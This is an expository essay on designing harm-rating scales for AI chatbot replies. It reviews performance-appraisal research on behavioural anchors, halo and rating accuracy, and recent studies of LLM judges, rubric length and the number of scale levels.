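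In the laboratory study *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, raters with more observed halo were more accurate on two of the measures described below. This can happen when the performances really are consistently good or bad, because spreading the scores out to avoid halo then makes them less accurate. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) later rejected or questioned every major part of the traditional view, including the beliefs that halo is harmful and that researchers should remove it.

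This reply weakens much of the evidence against BARS, but weakens the evidence for them just as much. The small advantages that Borman and Dunnette found were partly reductions in halo and leniency, as was part of the evidence for derived dimensions in the 1974 study. The comparison of technicians is harder to dismiss, since it included an outside criterion and BARS still showed no advantage.

### Four kinds of accuracy

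To measure accuracy, researchers needed performances with known levels. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) used videotapes of people performing two jobs. Fourteen experts carefully rated each performer, and Borman used their mean ratings as the reference to score the ratings of 146 college students. The experts agreed very closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97.

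Experts may agree less about harm. For a later study of this type, Pulakos had scripts written to show intended levels of performance, but a deployed chatbot's replies aren't written to show particular levels of harm. High expert agreement on clear, staged examples may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on ordinary ones.

Accuracy also has several parts, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach, in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, separated in the 1950s. For a harm scale, let $e_{ij}$ be a rater's level for reply $i$ on dimension $j$, minus the reference rating. With $n$ replies and $k$ dimensions, the mean squared error splits into four terms:

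$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\bar e_{i\cdot}-\bar e)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_j(\bar e_{\cdot j}-\bar e)^2 + \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}(e_{ij}-\bar e_{i\cdot}-\bar e_{\cdot j}+\bar e)^2$$

Here $\bar e$ is the rater's average error, $\bar e_{i\cdot}$ the average error on one reply and $\bar e_{\cdot j}$ the average error on one dimension. In order, the terms measure errors in:

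- **elevation**, the rater's overall level across all replies and dimensions;
- **differential elevation**, how harmful each reply is overall compared with the others;
- **stereotype accuracy**, how high each dimension runs on average, for instance whether the replies tend to carry more physical than financial risk;
- **differential accuracy**, how the replies differ within each dimension, once the other three are accounted for.

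Like weighted kappa, the calculation treats the levels as evenly spaced. In this invented example, each of the first four raters makes only one type of error.

| | Reply A, physical | Reply A, financial | Reply B, physical | Reply B, financial | Type of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |
| Rater 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Elevation |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Differential elevation |
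| Rater 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Stereotype accuracy |
| Rater 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Differential accuracy |
| Rater 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Mixed |

Raters 1 to 4 miss every reference rating by one level, so each has a mean squared error of 1, but their mistakes would have different consequences. Rater 1 would put too many replies over a release threshold, while rater 2 would exaggerate the gap between the two replies. Rater 3 would make a model look more physically dangerous and less financially dangerous than it is.

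Raters 4 and 5 show why halo is a poor measure of accuracy. Rater 5 gives each reply the same level on both dimensions, which is the maximum possible halo. Rater 4 separates the dimensions most widely and so has the least halo by one common measure. Yet rater 5 has a lower mean squared error (0.75) than rater 4, and a smaller error on differential accuracy itself (0.56 against 1).

Borman's version of differential accuracy is the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores for the same performers, calculated for each dimension and then averaged. It reflects how the rater orders and spaces the performers but ignores constant gaps, so raters 1 and 3 would both get perfect scores. It would therefore be a poor test of a harm rubric with a release threshold.

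Studies that compared formats on accuracy found differences, but no format was consistently the most accurate. Borman found in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) that format affected accuracy, but that the best format differed between jobs. In *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy* (1984), Pulakos had 144 people rate videotaped performances on BARS or behavioural observation scales, with different kinds of training or none. Ratings on BARS tended to be more accurate, though Pulakos advised caution about this result, and no combination of format and training was best throughout.

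The purpose of the rating may explain some of the inconsistency. Cambon and Steiner ran two experiments in which people rated seven videotaped targets. Some scales described what the target does (an honesty item might be "always admits his own mistakes"), and others described how people treat the target, such as going to that person for an objective opinion. Scales describing how people treat the target were better for telling targets apart and gave higher differential elevation, while those describing what the target does were better for distinguishing one target's strengths and weaknesses.

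A harm rubric might show the same pattern, though nobody appears to have tested this. Anchors that describe what a reply contains could suit profiling a model's risks, while anchors that describe what a reviewer should do with the reply could suit picking out the worst replies.

### What is left of the case for anchors

Behavioural anchors made little difference to ratings in the comparisons that isolated them, and the technicians' ratings were no more valid with BARS than without. But the format of a scale can matter. Gorman cites research on samples from 29 studies in which forced-choice scales, where raters must choose among equally flattering descriptions, were more valid than ordinary rating scales. Gorman also cites gains in accuracy from computer-adaptive scales, and Hoffman and colleagues later reported gains from scales that print definitions and examples beside each dimension.

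No study has fairly tested the full method. A fair test would compare the accuracy of ratings made on a BARS, using the dimensions the method produced, with the accuracy of ratings made on a quickly written scale. Pulakos also notes that in several studies where other formats beat BARS, the researchers had departed from the original procedures for building and scoring the scales.

Job interviews may be a closer parallel to harm rating than annual appraisals are, because interviewers score an answer they have just heard. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, calls BARS an essential part of structured interviews and associates them with better prediction, higher reliability and less bias. This is encouraging for harm scales, but it doesn't prove that the anchors caused these benefits, because employers who pay for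 such expensive scales may also write better questions and choose their interviewers more carefully.

The suggestion that the benefit comes from working out the dimensions is plausible but has little evidence behind it. If it is right, it is worth collecting real examples of harmful replies and checking whether new judges sort them into the intended categories, even if none of the examples becomes an anchor. In the invented retranslation exercise, the gambling reply failed as an anchor, but the designers learned from it that judges could not separate financial from psychological harm.

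Teams that build harm rubrics can easily repeat the old mistake of treating less leniency and halo as greater accuracy, because every rating run produces a distribution of scores, while reference ratings have to be made separately. Suppose a team rewrites its rubric, and the share of replies at level 1 falls from 90% to 70% while the correlations between dimensions also fall. By the standards of the 1970s, the new rubric has less leniency and less halo. But if 90% of the replies are harmless and belong at level 1, the new rubric rates at least 20% of all replies too high. To check, the team would need raters to apply both rubrics to the same replies, including some with reference ratings. Changing the dimensions and the anchors one at a time would also show which change had helped.

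## How specific should an anchor be?

Anchors may have made so little difference in the appraisal studies partly because raters found them hard to use. Raters have to use their own standards when an anchor is vague, and they may never see a case that matches a narrow one.

In this invented example, a designer writes the level 4 anchor for a five-level scale of physical harm in three ways.

| Type of anchor | Text |
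| --- | --- |
| Adjective | Serious |
| General description | A user who follows the reply could plausibly need hospital treatment or suffer lasting damage. |
| Narrow incident | The reply tells a user with a badly infected cut to wait a week before seeing a doctor. |

Raters apply each version to two replies. Reply A is the one about stopping blood-pressure tablets. Reply B tells a user with a badly infected cut to wait a week before seeing a doctor, but to go to hospital at once if the redness spreads or a fever starts.

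The word "serious" doesn't determine the level in either case. Two raters can both follow the rubric and still rate reply A differently. One who takes "serious" to mean life-threatening may choose level 3, while another who takes it to mean anything that needs a doctor may choose level 4.

With the general description, raters have to ask what could happen to someone who follows the reply. Stopping the tablets could cause a stroke, so reply A probably belongs at level 4, although raters could disagree about what counts as "plausibly". A user who follows all of reply B would go to hospital once the infection spread, so reply B probably belongs at a lower level. Raters may still disagree about reply B, but about how fast infections spread rather than what a word means.

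The narrow incident matches reply B almost word for word, so raters will probably agree on level 4. They may all be wrong, because the anchor leaves out the warning. The incident is less helpful for reply A, because each rater has to use a private standard again to decide whether stopping the tablets is as dangerous as neglecting the cut.

A narrow anchor, such as one that describes a single incident, can make raters agree more but rate less accurately when a reply resembles it. Few replies will resemble any one incident, because people ask chatbots about almost anything.

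### What goes wrong with narrow anchors

Hoffman and colleagues list several problems that psychologists found with the specific examples on behaviourally anchored scales. Borman observed in 1979 that raters may struggle to match the examples to what they saw, so they have to infer part of the rating. Bernardin and Smith pointed out in 1981 that two anchors at different levels can both describe the same person. Hauenstein and Foti added in 1989 that raters mistake an anchor for a requirement, when the designer meant it as one example among many.

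All three could happen with harm ratings. A rater who treats the infected cut as a requirement would not put reply A at level 4, because nobody in it has a cut. An LLM judge that applies anchors literally could do the same. The problem of two true anchors is easier to solve for harm than for job performance. A manager does good and bad things over a year, and there is no obvious rule for which should count, but a harm rubric can include a rule that raters use the highest level that applies, as Owiredu-Ashley's scale for agents does.

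An anchor can also mislead raters when it matches something they saw. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, had 180 people watch and rate videotaped lectures. The scales included examples of good or bad teaching that had occurred on the tape but were not typical of the lecturer. Ratings moved towards these examples. Half the raters read the scales before watching and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference. Murphy and Constans concluded that the anchors probably didn't change what people noticed, but may have changed what they recalled.

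The bias seems to be confined to the dimension whose anchors cause it. Two further studies in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989) altered the anchors on one dimension and found no sign that the bias spread to others. The paper predicts that this kind of bias will not substantially affect appraisals in organisations.

Recall should matter less when the whole reply is on the screen, though a rater who has read a long agent log relies on memory much like someone who has watched a lecture. If the rubric tells raters to score the worst thing in the log, one untypical but dangerous step should set the level, so a high anchor that draws attention to that step doesn't distort the rating. A low anchor could make the rating too low. Suppose the level 1 anchor is "advises the user to see a doctor", and a reply recommends a dangerous dose before ending with that advice. The anchor is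 true of the reply and might pull its rating down. No study appears to have repeated this experiment with harm ratings.

### General and specific anchors compared

In *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, Finley (1975) compared the two kinds of anchor directly, on scales for managers of small-town department stores. The specific anchors were incidents that had passed retranslation. To write the general ones, Finley restated each dimension's definition at a high, middle and low level. For the dimension "rewarding and motivating employees", the anchors were roughly these:

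| Level | General anchor | Specific anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Looks for every chance to praise employees | Tells an employee that she did a task better than the manager could have |
| Middle | Sometimes shows that she is pleased, but may not always praise exceptional work | Sometimes tells staff at closing time that they have achieved a lot |
| Low | Takes employees for granted and seldom praises them | Uses an employee's good suggestion without giving her credit |

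The specific middle anchor also fits an outstanding manager, who might thank the staff at closing time too. Finley noticed this flaw in such anchors generally. The general version avoids it by including a shortcoming. Harm scales could easily have the same flaw. For example, "recommends an unproven remedy for a headache" is a plausible level 2 anchor, but it also fits a reply that recommends a poisonous remedy. A general description can set an upper limit on the harm, such as "causes discomfort that passes without treatment".

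Seven district supervisors rated 53 store managers on the general scale and, about nine weeks later, on the specific one. Regional supervisors rated the same managers. The type of anchor did not significantly affect how well the two groups agreed. Ratings on the general scale differed more clearly between dimensions, while those on the specific scale showed less halo. The district supervisors' ratings correlated better with the managers' employment test scores on the specific scale in 12 comparisons and on the general scale in six. Finley judged the specific scale slightly better overall. However, chance could easily produce a 12–6 split, and the specific scale always came second, so practice or boredom may have affected the result.

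The anchors also differed in position. Finley placed the general statements at levels 6, 4 and 2 of a seven-level scale. He placed each specific incident at the average of the judges' ratings, and none averaged above 5.9. The best example of rewarding employees averaged 4.8, one level above the middle example. Averages tend to fall short of the ends of a scale because a judge who disagrees about an extreme incident can only pull its average towards the middle. On a harm scale, this could leave no example at the top level, where raters need the most help because they see few cases.

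Finley's results suggest that a designer can get ratings of much the same quality without collecting and scaling incidents for every level, though they do not show that general anchors are better. The supervisors had helped to develop the dimensions and incidents, so both scales benefited from that work.

### Examples that don't belong to a level

Hoffman and colleagues tried to keep the examples without having to match them to levels. Their frame-of-reference scales define each dimension and describe effective and ineffective behaviour, but don't tie either description to a number. For interpersonal sensitivity, raters read that an effective person builds rapport and attends to others' feelings, while an ineffective person is inattentive or alienates people. They then score ordinary items, such as whether the manager treats others with dignity.

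The examples took much less work to produce than retranslated incidents. Three members of the design team independently wrote definitions and examples, using management literature and an assessment centre's scoring procedures, then compared their versions.

Hoffman and colleagues first tested the scales on 321 managers who were about to start an executive MBA. Each manager's supervisor and some subordinates provided the ratings. They used a standard form for the 131 managers who enrolled in 2004 and 2005, and the new form for the 190 who enrolled from 2006 to 2008. The analysis compared 25 items, covering seven dimensions, that appeared on both forms.

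| | Standard form | Frame-of-reference form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance from dimensions | 19% | 31% |
| Variance from the source (supervisor or subordinate) | 32% | 30% |
| Error variance | 50% | 40% |
| Mean correlation between dimensions | 0.58 | 0.40 |

On the new form, scores for problem solving and stress tolerance depended more on those qualities and less on noise. But the researchers did not assign managers to forms at random, so differences between the yearly cohorts could explain some of the change. The redesign also dropped or replaced other items and dimensions, which could explain some of it too. The study had no reference ratings, so it can't show that the new ratings were more accurate.

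Hoffman and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in a laboratory experiment. They randomly assigned 151 students to use the new scale, a standard scale, or the standard scale with frame-of-reference training, which teaches a shared standard through discussion, practice and feedback. The students watched two videotaped meetings and rated the manager in each on five dimensions. Three experienced assessors had agreed on the reference ratings. Both scales included definitions and a checklist of behaviours, and the new scale added only examples of effective and ineffective performance. A trainer read these examples aloud with the rest of the form.

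The new scale and the training each improved accuracy by about the same amount, with a partial eta squared of 0.18 for the scale and 0.19 for the training. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in accuracy that the difference between two conditions accounts for, after setting aside other effects.

The overall figures don't show which kind of accuracy improved, and this matters for harm ratings. The new scale's clearest gain was on Borman's correlation measure, which is unaffected by a constant gap between a rater and the experts. Elevation, the error in a rater's overall level, averaged 0.71 with the standard scale, 0.63 with the new scale and 0.56 with training (lower is better). The paper reports the new scale's improvement in elevation as significant, but its printed means and standard deviations give a t statistic of about 1.65, too low for significance at the usual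 5% level. The same calculation for training gives about 3.4. The examples seem to have helped students see the pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but may have done less to help them place the levels correctly.

This makes sense because the form didn't mark where one level ended and the next began. A harm scale used for release decisions needs those boundaries. Free-standing examples could still help raters tell financial from psychological harm, but each level would also need its own description. This is an inference from students' ratings of two videos, and Hoffman and colleagues describe the gains as mostly small to moderate.

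### A definition of 300 lines

A designer can also respond to hard cases by writing a ruling for each one. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at Cisco for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. They call the document for each category a constitution, though it doesn't cover a model's general conduct. The harassment constitution runs to more than 300 lines and includes decision rules, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Under it, a rater should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour.

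An AI model does most of the drafting, and a person decides what the category should mean. Several models then label real conversations. Where they disagree, the drafting model traces the disagreement to a section of the text and proposes an edit, which the person can accept, change or reject.

To test the method, Berlin and Swanda had six models label conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. For harassing intent, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution. Disagreement fell much less for hate speech, which a short definition already captures fairly well. On hateful content, for example, disagreement between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

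These rates describe ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless. Each category's sample had 200 conversations that an automated pipeline had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that it had not. Berlin and Swanda weighted the flagged ones down to their share of real traffic, which was 0.88% for harassment. With those weights, each disagreement about a flagged conversation adds 0.044 to the rate per 1,000, while each disagreement about an unflagged one adds 0.99. A rate of 0.4 therefore implies about nine disagreements, all among the 200 flagged conversations, or 4.5% of them. For Opus and the full-sized GPT-5.4, whose rate was 1.0, the share of flagged conversations with a disagreement is probably about 11%.

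So the constitution almost eliminated disagreement about ordinary conversations but left a fair amount about suspicious ones. Some of the improvement comes from making the category smaller. The constitution excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI, both of which models had flagged under the paragraph definition. Models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree.

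Many of the remaining disagreements resemble the problem that Bernardin and Smith described. The models cited different provisions of the same document, all of which applied. In more than 20 cases, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. A longer rubric settles more cases but also has more rules that can conflict, so it needs an order of priority for them.

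#### People and the long definition

Berlin and Swanda also gave the constitutions to human annotators, who labelled 392 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The rates below are for intent, per 1,000 conversations.

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

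Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition. But the rule on piracy alone may explain most of the large gap for non-violent crime, where a rate of 301 per 1,000 is about 118 of the 392 requests. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film, and the paper counts 100 similar cases. A one-line reminder about piracy might have removed much of the disagreement. The annotators never worked from the short definition, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra detail helped or hindered them.

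Agreement also did not guarantee that the labels matched human judgement. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism, and labels based on it missed 65% of the HarmBench requests that counted as harassment. Many of the misses were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, which annotators had unanimously called harassment. Labels based on a later version still missed 48%.

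The study is encouraging for teams that use LLM judges, but weaker judges may not handle the detail. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, it over-flagged in 93% of cases, often because it reacted to a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. The study also used yes-or-no labels, while a five-level scale has four boundaries, each of which might need its own rulings. Berlin and Swanda didn't test the decision rules, boundary notes and examples separately, so the study doesn't show which parts of a constitution are worth writing for each boundary.

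### Does more text help an LLM judge?

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, varied the length of a rubric more directly. Four small models scored 12,100 essays by English learners, using the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5. Three of the models agreed with experts almost equally under the long and short rubrics (quadratic weighted kappas differed by less than 0.01), and agreed less without a rubric. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave higher scores as the rubric got longer, which lowered its agreement with the experts.

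Even the short rubric described every level in general terms, so the result doesn't suggest that single adjectives are enough. The experts' scores were available only as low, medium or high, so Yoshida had to merge levels 0 to 2 and levels 4 and 5 before comparing scores. The test therefore couldn't detect whether the longer text helped separate level 4 from level 5. All four models are also well behind current ones.

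The kind of text added may matter more than its length. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples and background information tended to bring LLM judges' ratings closer to people's, while more complex criteria tended to move them further apart. The effect depended on the judge. When judges rated the organisation of one set of essays, an edited rubric with examples and context raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human raters from 0.497 to 0.544, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.529. The human raters used the original rubric throughout, so identical wording may not be the best way to get the same ratings from people and models.

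A clearer rubric can also make judges agree more with each other without detectably changing how much they agree with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges apply each clause of a rubric, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses they disagreed on most. As a control, Claude also rewrote the same number of other clauses. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the estimate was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the criterion for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance.

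The likely reason is that an unclear clause has several possible meanings, and rewriting it requires choosing one. Han and Kim's editor had no access to the human ratings, so it had no basis for choosing the meaning the experts had in mind. Berlin and Swanda left that choice to a person. A designer of harm anchors can use disagreement between judges to find unclear wording, but needs a policy or a set of reference ratings to decide what the wording should mean.

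Some anchors can't be applied using only the text being rated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges came closest to human raters where a level described something visible in the text. They did worse where its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits or comparison group, as when raters judged an essay against those of other language learners. An anchor such as "unusually dangerous advice" has this problem because a judge that sees only one reply has no others to compare it with. "Gives a dose above the stated maximum" is better, as long as the rubric states the maximum.

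In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam grading, small LLM judges gave nearly the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric, and almost all of this effect came from the official answer. Without a rubric, scores rose and the judges' scores diverged. Harmful replies have no official answer, but a designer could supply the relevant facts for each prompt, for example that stopping some blood-pressure tablets suddenly can be dangerous. Whether this would make harm ratings as stable as exam grades is untested.

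Wording may also affect verdicts in less obvious ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. The paper links this to ambiguous wording but doesn't claim to have proved the cause. Another explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet, which a classifier could learn from their text.

### A fourth version of the anchor

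The evidence favours a general description that sets both a lower and an upper limit, with examples to illustrate it and rulings for the cases that divide raters. For the invented scale, the level 4 anchor might become:

> A user who follows the whole reply could plausibly need hospital treatment or suffer lasting damage, though death is unlikely. For example, the reply tells the user to stop taking blood-pressure tablets all at once, or to ignore a badly infected cut. Other replies belong at this level if the likely result is as bad. A warning lowers the level only if it would get the user to a doctor in time.

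The designer has now placed Reply A at level 4. Reply B resembles the second example, but the ruling on warnings requires raters to consider the advice about fever and spreading redness before they choose a level. They could still disagree about whether a user who waited for those signs would reach a doctor in time. A medical expert could settle that question and add the answer to the rubric.

Five anchors of this length would total roughly 350 words, about as long as the full rubric in Yoshida's study and far shorter than Cisco's constitutions. No study appears to have tested this combination on harm levels. Its faults are most likely to show up on replies that look like an example but differ in some important way, as reply B does, and on replies that resemble no example.

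## How many levels should the scale have?

Five anchors like the one above take about 350 words. Ten would take about 700, and the designer would have to define nine boundaries instead of four. The extra levels are worth this work only if raters can tell adjacent levels apart.

In this invented example, one rater always sees more harm in a reply than the other does, by a tenth of the scale's length. The levels are equally wide, both raters put the boundaries in the same places, and the replies spread evenly along the scale.

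| Number of levels | Replies given different levels | Size of each miss (share of the distance from bottom to top level) | Average miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 44% | 25% | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% | 11% |

The raters see the same harm in every row. Adding levels turns a few large disagreements into many small ones, so the percentage of exact matches is a poor way to compare scales of different lengths. A release rule that splits the scale at its midpoint would work as well with two levels as with ten, because the raters would disagree about 11% of replies either way.

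Ten levels let the raters rank replies that two levels would group together. Here that detail is real, because both raters put the replies in the same order. If the gap between their scores varied at random from one reply to the next, much of the detail would be noise.

### What rating research found

In their 1980 review, Landy and Farr concluded that going beyond five categories did not make ratings more reliable, and that reliability fell with fewer than three categories or more than nine. The National Research Council cites this advice and adds that later work also found little to gain beyond five.

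Other researchers arrived at different numbers, and *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) collects many of them. Symonds recommended seven categories in 1924. In the 1950s, Bendig found that agreement between raters was about the same with three, five, seven or nine categories and lower with 11. Matell and Jacoby compared scales of two to 19 categories in 1971 and concluded that two or three might be enough. In a 1985 computer simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, agreement rose with the number of categories up to seven and improved only trivially after that, even at 100.

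Preston and Colman then ran their own comparison. They had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited on five aspects of service, such as promptness. Each person did this on 11 scales, which had from two to 11 levels or ran from 0 to 100, and 129 of them repeated the exercise one to three weeks later. A selection of the results:

| Levels | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with an overall rating of the service | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
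| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 72.9 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten levels and think the popularity of five is less justified, but their significance tests only weakly support this. Scales with two to four levels did worse on several measures, but the five-level scale did not differ significantly from any longer one in reliability, validity or power to discriminate. These short scales also did worse partly because coarse scores vary less, which tends to lower correlations.

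These results are hard to apply to harm ratings. The respondents each rated their own visit, so the study measures how consistently people repeat their own ratings rather than how well they agree about the same thing. The scales also had labels only at the two ends, so respondents could choose between a 6 and a 7 by feel, while a harm rater has to match a reply to a written anchor.

Harm ratings are also lopsided. In the study by Ford and colleagues, 89% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were at level 1, which left 11% for the other four levels. A nine-level scale would spread that 11% over eight levels, and a team would need far more replies to find out whether raters could tell those levels apart. Five levels therefore seem a reasonable starting point, though the appraisal evidence doesn't rule out four or seven.

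### People and models on three scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of a scale affects how well models agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, sentence similarity, summaries and chatbot answers.

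To compare the groups, Li and colleagues averaged the 12 people's scores for each item, averaged the six models' scores, and calculated the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the two averages:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{V - E}{V + E + 2(G - E)/n}$$

$n$ is the number of items, $V$ measures how much the items differ, $G$ measures how much the two groups differ in their overall level, and $E$ measures the remaining variation. If the models score everything a point higher than people do, $G$ grows and the coefficient falls.

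Over all 150 items, agreement between people and models was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. It varied much more between tasks:

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
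| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale produced the highest agreement with people on four of the six tasks, including toxicity, the task closest to harm rating. But each task had only 25 items, so chance could account for many of the differences between scales. The choice of judge model mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agreement was at least 0.760 on every scale.

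The study also doesn't show that six levels are better than 11. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale (a rater could give 3.7 out of 5), so they varied the range of numbers rather than the number of levels. If finer distinctions had been the problem, the 0–100 scale should have done worst, but it came a close second. One possible explanation is that people and models have different habits with marks out of ten, though the study did not test this.

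A team that moves from a 0–10 scale to a 0–5 scale can't simply halve its old scores, because a model may rate the same item differently on each scale. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. A model's own scores agreed closely for toxicity (0.949 on average) but less well for chatbot answers (0.740), where Mistral's agreement was only 0.479.

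#### Agreement within a group and between groups

On the truthfulness items, scored from 0 to 5, the human panel had an internal reliability of 0.881 and the model panel 0.820, but agreement between the two panels was only 0.565. This can happen when the members of each panel share a standard that the other panel doesn't. If every model rates a half-true answer as mostly true and every person rates it as mostly false, each panel will agree internally but disagree with the other.

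Over all the items, reliability was 0.957 for people and 0.944 for models. These figures appear to describe the average of a whole panel rather than one rater. If so, the standard conversion gives about 0.65 for a single person and 0.74 for a single model. Averaging over more raters cancels out their individual quirks but leaves any bias they share, so a harm team that reports a reliability of 0.95 among its LLM judges still has to compare their ratings with people's.

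### Which levels models use

Raters may also avoid some levels, which leaves the scale with fewer levels in practice. In *StereoTales*, models and 247 people in the UK used five levels to rate how strongly they agreed that an association, such as one between high income and being Jewish, reinforces a harmful stereotype. Both groups chose level 1 in roughly 14% of ratings, but the models tended to avoid level 5, the top level. They chose it in only 1.7% of ratings, compared with 5.2% for people, and mostly used level 4 instead.

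Yet the models' average ratings were more spread out than the people's, with a standard deviation of 0.76 against 0.59. This is possible because the models disagreed less about each association, with a mean standard deviation of 0.61 against 1.00 among people. For example, if four people rate one association 5, 5, 3 and 1 and a milder one 4, 3, 1 and 1, their averages are 3.5 and 2.25. If four models all rate the first association 4 and rate the second 2, 2, 1 and 1, their averages are 4 and 1.5, which are twice as far apart even though no model used level 5.

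For a harm scale, this would matter most when a single rating triggers a decision. If the judges behaved like these models, a rule that sends every level 5 reply to urgent review would rarely fire, even if the judges' average ratings separated the worst replies well from the rest. But level 5 in *StereoTales* meant strong agreement rather than extreme harm, so judges might behave differently if the anchor described, for example, a likely death.

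Not all models avoid the ends of a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who present *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with LLM judges, found that Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of chatbot conversations clustered towards the extremes. Teams therefore need to check whether each judge avoids or favours the ends of the scale.

### Yes-or-no questions instead of levels

*Autorubric* lets a designer combine ordered levels, yes-or-no questions and unordered categories, and sends each criterion to the model judge separately. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it by having Gemini 3 Flash rate 100 synthetic conversations on six criteria. For factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, the judge matched the reference rating on 87% of conversations. For the four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly on 38% to 58%, but came within one level on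 85% to 93%.

These figures may overstate how well yes-or-no questions work. A judge that guesses has a 50% chance of being right with two options and a lower chance with more, and a difference that would count as a one-level miss on a longer scale often disappears when there are only two answers. Factual accuracy may also be easier to judge than helpfulness, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. They don't rank the formats, but they advise using yes-or-no questions where there is a defensible threshold and ordered levels where the gradations mean something.

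Two levels can be enough for ranking models. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) graded research reports from three AI systems against detailed criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Counting partly satisfied criteria as not satisfied lowered the best system's score from 67.7% to 61.5% but left the three systems in the same order.

A yes-or-no question can be as vague as a level, though, because "harmful" leaves raters to use their own standards in the same way as "serious" does. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, pairs of annotators labelled replies as harmful or safe. They disagreed on 27.2% of 525 prompt–reply pairs, and their average kappa was only 0.31. The yes-or-no comparison between experts and an LLM judge in *MHSafeEval* gave similar kappas of 0.33 to 0.39, even though the percentage of matches was high.

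More concrete questions might do better. The level 4 anchor for physical harm could become three:

- Could a user who follows the whole reply plausibly need hospital treatment or suffer lasting damage?
- Is death a likely result?
- Does the reply include a warning that would get the user to a doctor in time?

A program would assign level 4 if the answers were yes, no and no. If two raters' answers led to different levels, the designer could see whether they disagreed about the danger or the warning. But more questions create more chances to disagree. If two raters agree on each question 90% of the time, and agreement on one question is independent of agreement on the others, they give the same three answers for about 73% of replies. Some of the differences won't change the level, but a difference on the first question usually will.

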